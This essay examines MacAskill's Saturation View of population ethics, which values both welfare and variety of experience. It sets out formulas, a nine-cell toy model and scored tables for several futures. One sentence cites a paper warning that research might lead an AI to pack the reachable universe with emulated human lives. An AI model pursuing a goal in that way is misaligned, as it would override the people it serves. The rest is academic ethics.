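Livermore faces this problem in an example about a medicine that can save either a small group with a rare culture or the same number of people from a large, homogeneous group. Valuing variety favours saving the small group. He suggests that equal respect for people may override variety here. He thinks variety might matter more in allocating a fertility treatment, which mainly affects who will exist.

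Counting experiences reduces the problem but doesn't remove it. Most of what members of a rare culture feel, such as hunger or affection, is familiar everywhere, so saving them would protect less variety than you'd expect from the uniqueness of their lives. But if some of their experiences are found nowhere else, saving them still counts for more under the theory.

### What the distance index leaves out

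Heteric welfarists can satisfy the anti-sadism constraint by letting only good experiences or lives into the index. This creates an odd jump at the line between good and bad. Suppose somebody has a unique life with a welfare of −0.01 that would add 10 to the index if it were good. Raising its welfare to 0.01 increases total welfare by only 0.02 but adds 10 to the index.

The index also doesn't depend on how many individuals of each type exist. A billion horses, one cat and one octopus score the same as equal numbers of all three. A civilization could therefore fill the universe with hedonium, keep one specimen of every other good life in a small colony, and receive the maximum score for variety. This would hardly satisfy anyone who dislikes monocultures. Some indexes used in ecology give higher scores when types are more evenly balanced, but they don't measure how different the types are.

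### Lighting a map of experiences

The Saturation View avoids both problems by making the contribution of each experience depend on how good it is and how many similar ones exist. Forethought's draft explains it with a colour wheel that starts dark. Each point on the wheel is a possible type of experience, with a lamp over it. A good experience sends current to the lamp over its own type and, more weakly, to the lamps nearby. The better the experience, the more current it sends. Each increase in current brightens a lamp by less than the one before, and no lamp ever quite reaches full brightness. A good world lights up as much of the wheel as possible.

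The draft's appendix turns this into a formula. For each type s, we first add up the good experiences at or near s:

I⁺(s) = Σ f(uᵢ) κ(d(tᵢ, s) / R(|uᵢ|)), over all i with uᵢ > 0

We calculate I⁻(s) in the same way for bad experiences, using the size of their negative welfare. The value of a world w is then

V(w) = ∫ C(s) φ(I⁺(s)) dμ(s) − ∫ C(s) φ(I⁻(s)) dμ(s)

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| tᵢ, uᵢ | The type and the welfare of experience i. The world w is a list of these pairs |
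| d(t, s) | The distance between two types, which is smaller the more similar they are |
| f | The amount of intensity that an experience contributes. By default, it equals the experience's welfare |
| R | Reach, or how far an experience's light spreads. It may be greater for better experiences, but has an upper limit |
| κ | Falloff, which is 1 at the experience's own type, decreases with distance and is 0 from the edge of its reach |
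| I⁺(s), I⁻(s) | The total intensity of good and of bad experiences at type s |
| φ | The saturation function, which turns intensity into brightness. It starts at 0, rises ever more slowly and approaches 1 |
| C(s) | The cap density, or how much value there is to gain at s at full brightness. Its total over the map is finite |
| μ | The size of each region of the map, which we need in order to add up value over all types |

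For example, suppose an experience has a welfare of 6 and a reach of 2, and its light falls off evenly with distance. It adds 6 to the intensity at its own type, 3 at types 1 away, and nothing at types 2 or more away.

The saturation function makes each further near-copy of an experience add less value, and it caps their total value. One of the draft's examples is φ(x) = x/(1 + xᵏ)^(1/k), which stays close to a straight line for longer if k is larger. Suppose k is 10 and one unit of intensity stands for trillions of good experiences. Raising a type's intensity from 0 to 0.5 then raises its brightness to almost exactly 0.5. Going from 0.5 to 1 adds about 0.43, but going from 1 to 2 adds only about 0.07.

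MacAskill prefers functions of this shape, on which copies keep nearly their full value until there are very many of them. A colony with one specimen of everything would therefore add little value beyond its welfare. These functions also remove the jump at the line between good and bad, because an experience with welfare close to 0 adds almost no intensity.

However many copies a monoculture contains, it covers only the region of the map around its own type, and the draft assumes that this always leaves out some minimum amount of the map's value. MacAskill suspects that we would need trillions of trillions of different kinds of life or experience to get close to the best possible world. If so, even a joyful and diverse human future might achieve only a small fraction of the possible value. In his replies to readers of the Forethought draft, he gives the example of a civilization with every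 kind of human life but no minds very unlike ours.

The formula has no separate term for equality. If f rises more slowly at higher levels of welfare, the theory gives some priority to people who are badly off. One reader worried that in a world of a billion moderately good lives, the theory would give any extra resources to a single tycoon, because no tycoons exist yet. MacAskill accepts that this can happen. But the tycoon's experiences would also have to be of a new kind, because a difference in welfare isn't a difference in type.

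#### Why unconscious complexity scores zero

Bostrom's uninhabited society adds no experiences to the list, so I⁺ and I⁻ are 0 for every type. Since φ(0) = 0, the society's value is also 0, however much machinery it has and however intricate that machinery is.

This result depends on what goes on the list. The formula also allows other things with a welfare level, such as satisfied preferences. Someone who thinks unconscious machines can have preferences that matter could therefore give the society a positive score.

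The complexity of an experience can be part of its type, so a world with both simple and elaborate pleasures may cover more of the map of experience types than a world with only one of them. But this doesn't make elaborate pleasures better than simple ones. Anyone who wants to favour elaborate pleasures could assign them a higher cap density C, but would then need to defend that choice.

Complex suffering can only lower a world's score, because it counts toward I⁻, which the formula subtracts. Replacing someone's good experiences with bad ones reduces I⁺ and increases I⁻, so the theory satisfies the anti-sadism constraint.

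The ceiling on value also means the theory can avoid implying that enough barely good lives outweigh any number of excellent ones, as long as barely good experiences can cover only a limited part of the map. The ceiling also keeps tiny chances of enormous populations from dominating every decision.

### Three ways to count suffering

Subtracting the bad from the good leaves open whether suffering should also saturate. The draft considers three options.

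One option is to let only good experiences saturate and count all suffering in full. This limits the total good but not the total bad. Suppose the best possible world is worth 1,000. We can have a million units of suffering for certain, or take a gamble that nearly always leads to the best possible world but has a one-in-a-trillion chance of 10²⁰ units of suffering. The gamble has an expected value of about −100 million, so under this rule we should choose the million units of suffering. The same holds even if the 10²⁰ units come entirely from lives that are almost worth living.

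MacAskill finds this very hard to accept. Livermore also counts repeated suffering in full, but his theory doesn't require a limit on the total good, so he can avoid this imbalance. Tiny chances of huge outcomes may still dominate his decisions, though.

Another option is to make the limits symmetric, so that the worst possible world is as bad as the best is good. In our example, they would be −1,000 and 1,000. The remaining option is to put the lower limit further from zero, perhaps at −1,000,000. Then no amount of happiness could make up for a sufficiently large and varied population of suffering lives. For example, if the suffering counts for −2,000, adding every possible good brings the total only to −1,000. MacAskill isn't sure whether this is a problem or an advantage. People who think preventing severe suffering is especially important will probably see it as an advantage.

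#### Cheap suffering

Under both of these options, additional suffering counts for almost nothing once there is enough of it. With the saturation function from our example, a type of torture at an intensity of 10 has reached all but about a hundred-billionth of its possible brightness. However many more people undergo similar torture, the world can't get worse by more than that remainder, so a faint pleasure of a new kind could outweigh it. In general, for any amount of suffering, there are situations in which the theory ranks adding both that suffering and one barely good life above doing nothing.

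The pain is as bad for the next victim as it was for the earlier ones, so this conclusion is terrible. It also shows that the anti-sadism constraint guarantees little. Under the theory, someone's suffering never makes a world better, but it can count for almost nothing.

MacAskill thinks the strongest argument against his view comes from highly negative worlds. He replies that any theory with a limit on how bad a world can be has a similar problem. Suppose you think the universe is equally likely to be otherwise empty or to already contain an enormous amount of suffering. You can do nothing, or take an action that creates one barely good life if the universe is empty and a trillion suffering lives if it isn't. On a theory with such a limit, the action has the higher expected value if the existing suffering is close enough to the limit.

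He concludes that we have to accept that more suffering matters little once there is already enough of it, let tiny chances of vast suffering dominate our decisions, or stop maximizing expected value. This is a good reply to people who already want a lower limit, but it doesn't answer those who would rather let the tiny chances dominate than treat the torture of a trillion people as negligible.

He also suggests making the lower limit astronomically large, so that additional suffering counts for little only when there are astronomical numbers of near-copies. That makes the problem rarer, but people also reject repetitive futures because of cases with that many near-copies. It is hard to justify trusting our intuitions about joy in such cases while dismissing our intuitions about torture.

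### Lives that nobody here can affect

Many people think that lives we can't affect should make no difference to how we rank our options. This principle is called separability. If P and P′ are two populations we could create, and population Q exists either way, then P is better than P′ exactly when P and Q together are better than P′ and Q together.

The Saturation View violates separability, the principle that the ranking of two options should not depend on people whom neither option affects. Suppose we can found either a colony of musicians, with an intensity of 0.5 in one region of the map, or a colony of gardeners, with an intensity of 0.4 in another. Each region can be worth at most 1. If nobody else exists, the musicians are better, by 0.5 to 0.4. But if a distant civilization that neither colony will ever hear of has already raised the musicians' region to an intensity of 1, the new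 musicians add only about 0.07, while the gardeners still add 0.4 and are now the better choice.

Anyone who values variety has to accept some cases like this, but Forethought's draft argues that the damage is limited. A population's footprint is the part of the map that it lights at all. If Q's footprint doesn't overlap with P's or P′'s, Q makes no difference. If a region needs trillions of trillions of trillions of copies to get halfway to full brightness, even overlapping populations of ordinary size can be added together. MacAskill compares this to Newton's mechanics, which is accurate enough except in unusual conditions.

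A standard objection to theories of this kind is that they would require us to study ancient Egypt before deciding whether to have children. On the Saturation View, ancient Egyptians affect this decision only if enormous numbers of people very like our children lived among them and elsewhere. MacAskill adds that if trillions of exact replicas of Egyptian society had already existed, it would seem natural to create something else.

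This answer works well for Egypt but less well for aliens, who may already have had every kind of experience we could bring about. A reader of MacAskill's replies about the Forethought draft raised the same problem for an infinite universe, where every possible experience might occur infinitely often, so nothing we do would make a difference.

The draft concedes that we may well live in such a universe. It suggests using a number system with infinitely small quantities, so that one more happy life still makes the world better by an infinitely small amount. We can then say that saving someone is better than not saving them, but this is a strange account of why we should save them.

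Livermore's rule also violates separability, and more abruptly. On Weitzman's index, a single exact duplicate anywhere in the universe reduces a life's contribution to variety to zero. The life still adds its welfare, however many duplicates exist. On the Saturation View, duplicates make a difference only in vast numbers, but they can eventually remove nearly all of the life's value.

### Who draws the map

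Both rules depend on how far apart a map places different experiences. If one kind of hedonium can score at most 1, its builders could raise the score to nearly 1,000 by giving the same bliss a thousand different background colours, but only on a map that places those colours far enough apart. The score would stay at 1 on a map that places them all at the same point. Someone who thinks all happy human lives are basically alike could even draw a map on which a varied civilization scores little better than hedonium.

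MacAskill's draft says that, for now, we can treat types and distances as "mathematical structures that generate the axiology we want", where an axiology is a theory of which outcomes are better. It leaves open whether an independent notion of similarity could replace them. Cosmos Institute objects that he and his collaborators have fitted the types and distances to their own moral intuitions rather than to facts about the world.

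MacAskill assumes that barely good experiences can light only a limited part of the map. One defence he gives is that only "variety worth having" counts, and that we can tell which variety this is partly from our conviction that barely good lives can't outweigh excellent ones. But then the theory's agreement with this conviction is no evidence for the theory. He also argues, independently of this conviction, that some experiences, such as creative insight, don't seem to have a barely good form. That is a claim about experiences, and it could turn out to be false.

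We can fit a theory to our judgements about cases, since most ethical theories rely on such judgements, but it becomes a problem if we adjust the map of distances whenever we dislike a result. Weitzman's work on cranes shows the advantage of taking the distances from an independent source. He took the distances between fifteen species from DNA and, after consulting experts, estimated each one's chance of extinction in the wild over fifty years. The whooping crane's chance was 35% and the sandhill crane's was 1%. Yet a small improvement in the sandhill's chance of survival would add more than twice as much expected diversity as an equal improvement in the whooping crane's, because the whooping crane has several close relatives and the sandhill has none.

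Few people who love whooping cranes would have chosen this result, and we could never get such an unwelcome result from a map that we keep adjusting to fit our verdicts. No one has a measure like DNA distance for experiences. The best substitute may be to settle the distances between easy pairs before comparing whole futures. Livermore, for example, notes that the experiences of two American students resemble each other more than they resemble those of a Sumerian farmer in 2500 BCE. If a map based on many such pairs then ranks a future we like below one we don't, we have a reason to reconsider our preference as well as the map.

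## Comparing six futures with numbers

We can't yet use the Saturation View to score a real future because nobody has made the map of experiences it needs. But Forethought's draft includes a toy version with only nine types of experience, small enough to work through by hand. We can use the toy version to score a few simple futures and compare the results with rankings by entropy and by total welfare.

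### The nine-cell model

The model arranges the nine types in a 3-by-3 grid. The eight outer cells are for experiences with a welfare of at least 0.01 or at most −0.01. The centre cell is for experiences closer to zero than that. To score a world:

1. Take each experience in an outer cell and divide its welfare equally among that cell and every cell that touches it, including diagonally. A corner has three neighbours, so four cells get a quarter each. An edge cell (the middle of a side) has five neighbours, so six cells get a sixth each. An experience in the centre keeps all its welfare in its own cell.
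2. Add up what each cell receives, keeping good and bad welfare separate. These sums are the intensities.
3. Turn each intensity x into brightness with the saturation function φ(x) = x/(x + 1). An intensity of 1 gives a brightness of 0.5, and an intensity of 3 gives 0.75.
4. Add up the brightness from good experiences and subtract the brightness from bad ones.

The draft gives an example of a world with four experiences. Two are in the red cell, a corner, with welfares of 3 and 5. One is in the purple cell, the edge next to it, with a welfare of 6. The last is in the turquoise cell, another corner, with a welfare of −4.

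The red experiences total 8, so they add 2 to each of four cells. The purple one adds 1 to each of six cells, including red's four. Four cells then have an intensity of 3 and two have an intensity of 1, so the good experiences are worth 4 × 0.75 + 2 × 0.5 = 4. The turquoise experience puts a negative intensity of 1 in four cells, which subtracts 4 × 0.5 = 2. The world's value is therefore 4 − 2 = 2, although its total welfare is 10.

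### Six futures and three scores

The scores for the six futures below are new calculations from the draft's rules and don't appear in the draft. Every subject has one experience, with a welfare of either 1 or −1.

- **Varied joys:** 24 happy subjects, three in each of the eight outer cells.
- **Uniform joy:** 24 happy subjects, all in the same edge cell.
- **Diverse hell:** 24 suffering subjects, three in each outer cell.
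- **Uniform hell:** 24 suffering subjects, all in the same edge cell.
- **Mixed world:** the happy subjects from varied joys together with the suffering subjects from diverse hell.
- **Uninhabited:** equal numbers of sixteen kinds of machine, and no subjects.

The two hells contain the same amount of suffering, unlike the pair that MacAskill describes, in which Uniform Hell contains more.

| Future | Entropy over kinds (bits) | Total welfare | Toy value |
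|---|---|---|---|
| Varied joys | 3 | 24 | 6.38 |
| Uniform joy | 0 | 24 | 4.80 |
| Diverse hell | 3 | −24 | −6.38 |
| Uniform hell | 0 | −24 | −4.80 |
| Mixed world | 4 | 0 | 0 |
| Uninhabited | 4 | 0 | 0 |

A world with n equally common kinds of thing has an entropy of log₂ n bits, so eight kinds give 3 bits and sixteen give 4.

In uniform joy, the 24 units of welfare are spread over six cells, so each cell has an intensity of 4 and a brightness of 0.8, and the toy value is 6 × 0.8 = 4.80. In varied joys, the four corners each have an intensity of 1.75, the four edges each have 3 and the centre has 5, so the toy value is 4 × 0.636 + 4 × 0.75 + 0.833, or about 6.38. The hells have the same intensities, but negative.

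### What critics would say about each ranking

Entropy is highest for the mixed world and the uninhabited one, and it is the same for varied joys and diverse hell. Tormenting half of the 24 happy subjects in uniform joy would raise it from 0 to 1 bit. *Is diversity good?* (2007) similarly argues that if diversity were the most important good and most people were smart and healthy, we would have to promote stupidity and sickness. The paper allows that diversity may be one good among others, but an entropy score doesn't measure the others.

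The ranking also depends on what we count as a kind of experience. If each of the 24 subjects in uniform joy had a different colour of wallpaper, and we counted these as 24 kinds, the entropy would be 4.58 bits, the highest in the table.

Total welfare avoids these mistakes, but it ranks varied joys and uniform joy as equally good. People who value variety will object. *Replication Ethics* (2017), for example, argues that sufficiently similar lives are worth at most a little more than the same number of identical ones. It warns against research that might lead to an AI trying to fit as many emulated human lives as possible into the reachable universe.

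The paper also proves that if the space of possible lives is compact, a very large civilization can't avoid near-copies by making everyone different. Compact roughly means that there can't be infinitely many lives that all differ from each other by some minimum amount. A large enough population must then contain two lives as similar as you like, so we have to decide how much near-copies are worth.

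People who don't value variety will defend the tie. Paolo Lammens, commenting on MacAskill's summary of the Forethought draft, argued that a penalty for uniformity counts boredom twice, because if the subjects in uniform joy were bored, their total would already be less than 24. On this view, the toy model's 4.80 penalizes them for boredom they don't feel.

The toy model ranks the two joyful futures correctly by MacAskill's standards, but many of his readers will dislike how it ranks the two hells. Diverse hell scores a third worse than uniform hell, even though each victim suffers equally in both. Adding victims could never make uniform hell the worse of the two, so the model ranks a trillion people undergoing the same torture as better than 24 people undergoing eight different ones. This is because one type of suffering can affect at most six cells, so its score never falls below −6, while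 the 24 victims of varied torture score −6.38.

Cosmos Institute objects to capping suffering because a billion tortured lives could then count the same as a trillion. In the toy model, the two scores differ by less than one ten-millionth. That result is very hard to defend, and a bigger grid would not change it, because each type of torture would still count only up to a limit.

In this model, one happy subject can also outweigh the suffering of many new victims. Suppose we add 24 more victims to uniform hell, along with one happy subject in an edge cell. The new victims lower the score by only 0.53, from −4.80 to −5.33. The happy subject raises it by 0.86, because no good experience has lit any cell yet. The world's score therefore rises to about −4.48.

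The mixed world and the uninhabited one tie in all three columns, although hardly anyone would be indifferent between them. People who think preventing suffering matters most would choose the uninhabited world, with only its machines. Others might choose the mixed world for its 24 happy subjects. The ties in total welfare and toy value depend on the assumption that a unit of suffering exactly cancels a unit of joy, and we can change that assumption without changing anything else.

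### How much welfare variety can replace

Varied joys would still match uniform joy with only about 46% of its welfare, since eleven units spread evenly over the eight outer cells score almost exactly 4.80. If the same 24 people could live in either future, the model would give the same score to a uniform world where each has a welfare of 1 and a varied world where each has about 0.46. That is a large sacrifice for a pattern nobody experiences, and it makes Thornley's objection that someone must be worse off much stronger than it is when varied lives are only slightly less good.

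But the exchange rate depends heavily on population size. The next table multiplies either the number of subjects or their welfare by the same factor in both futures.

| Total welfare | Varied joys | Uniform joy | Advantage of variety | Share of welfare needed to match uniform joy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.24 | 0.233 | 0.231 | 1% | 99% |
| 2.4 | 1.85 | 1.71 | 8% | 91% |
| 24 | 6.38 | 4.80 | 33% | 46% |
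| 240 | 8.64 | 5.85 | 48% | 8% |

At a tenth of the original scale, the advantage of variety falls from about 33% to 8%, and at a hundredth it nearly disappears. If variety reduces total welfare by 5%, uniform joy scores higher at the smallest scale in the table, where varied joys would need 99% of uniform joy's welfare to match its score. Varied joys still score higher at the other three scales.

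This fits only loosely with the claim in MacAskill's summary for Forethought that the view behaves like the total view at small scales, because the toy model's saturation function starts to bend with the first subject. Consider the two people in sealed rooms from *The reified referent*. If each experience has a welfare of 1 and the two types are on opposite edges of the grid, the world with a massage and a meal scores 1.61, while the world with two meals scores 1.50. A 7% bonus for such a small difference seems absurd.

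The draft's preferred kind of function avoids this result. With φ(x) = x/(1 + x¹⁰)^(1/10), both worlds in the sealed-room example score 2.00, the same as their total welfare. With 2.4 units of welfare, varied joys and uniform joy both score 2.40. With 24 units, they score about 9.00 and 6.00, so variety raises the score by 50% instead of 33%. When variety starts to matter, and how suddenly, depends on the shape of the curve, so anyone who cites a figure such as 33% in favour of a varied future should say which curve produced it.

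### Four ways to score the hells

The toy model treats joy and suffering alike. A variant from MacAskill's replies to readers of the Forethought draft has only one type of suffering, which affects the whole grid equally. In this variant, 24 units of suffering put an intensity of 24/9, or about 2.67, in every cell. Each cell then has a negative brightness of about 0.727, so both hells score −6.55.

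We can compare this with counting suffering in full, without saturation, or with keeping the symmetric rule but multiplying the negative side by a factor such as 2.

| Rule for suffering | Diverse hell | Uniform hell | Mixed world |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same as for joy | −6.38 | −4.80 | 0 |
| One type that reaches every cell | −6.55 | −6.55 | −0.17 |
| No saturation | −24 | −24 | −17.62 |
| Same as for joy, but doubled | −12.76 | −9.60 | −6.38 |

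If all suffering is treated as a single type, a trillion victims always count as worse than 24, whichever tortures they undergo. The drawback is that additional suffering then counts for less and less, even when it is of a new kind. A second group of 24 people suffering in entirely new ways would lower the score by only about 1.03, less than a sixth of the drop from the first group. Under the original rule, a new kind of torment counts for more than another copy of an old one.

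Counting suffering in full removes that problem, but it also makes the mixed world terrible. The joy in it is worth 6.38, and no amount of joy can be worth more than 9, so any world with more than 9 units of suffering has a negative score. Most people would probably not accept that ten people in mild pain outweigh any number of happy lives.

The choice of rule could matter outside thought experiments. A reader of MacAskill's replies about the Forethought draft suggested that if suffering saturates, the suffering of farm animals is less bad than many people assume, because so many animals suffer in similar ways. This worry is serious for the toy model, in which multiplying the victims in uniform hell by ten makes the score only 22% worse. It is much weaker for the version MacAskill prefers, which has a softer curve and would count farm animals at nearly full value unless the number of near-copies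 were astronomical.

### Results that come from the grid

On any grid, the uninhabited future would score 0 and the joyful futures would score above the hells. Several other results are artefacts of having only nine cells:

- **Where a monoculture sits matters too much.** If we move uniform joy from an edge to a corner, its 24 units reach only four cells and its value falls from 4.80 to 3.43. The advantage of varied joys then rises from 33% to 86%, although nobody's experience has become any better, worse or more unusual.
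- **Two types can beat eight.** If half the happy subjects are in one edge cell and half are in the opposite one, the world scores 6.40, slightly more than varied joys. Between them, the two types reach the whole grid, while the eight types put too much intensity in the centre and too little in the corners.
- **The brightest cell is empty.** In varied joys, the centre has the highest intensity, but nobody in that world has an experience of the centre's type. The model gives the world 0.83 of its 6.38 points for that cell.
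- **The mixed world's −0.17 means very little.** Under the rule with one type of suffering, the world scores below zero only because the suffering spreads perfectly evenly over the grid and the joys don't.
- **A monoculture can do too well.** One edge type lights six of the nine cells, so variety can never be worth more than a 50% bonus at equal welfare, if the monoculture is on an edge. On a map as large as the one MacAskill has in mind, a big enough varied civilization could be worth vastly more than any monoculture.

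Barely good lives, however, score low because of the model's rules. Suppose that 24,000 people each have a welfare of 0.001. Their total is 24, the same as in the joyful futures, but the rules put them all in the centre cell, where they score only 0.96. If they could spread over the eight outer cells instead, they would score 6.38, the same as varied joys. Lammens called this kind of restriction "philosophical wishful thinking", and thought it equally plausible that barely good lives could be more diverse than excellent ones. The low score in the toy model doesn't support the restriction, though MacAskill has other arguments for it.
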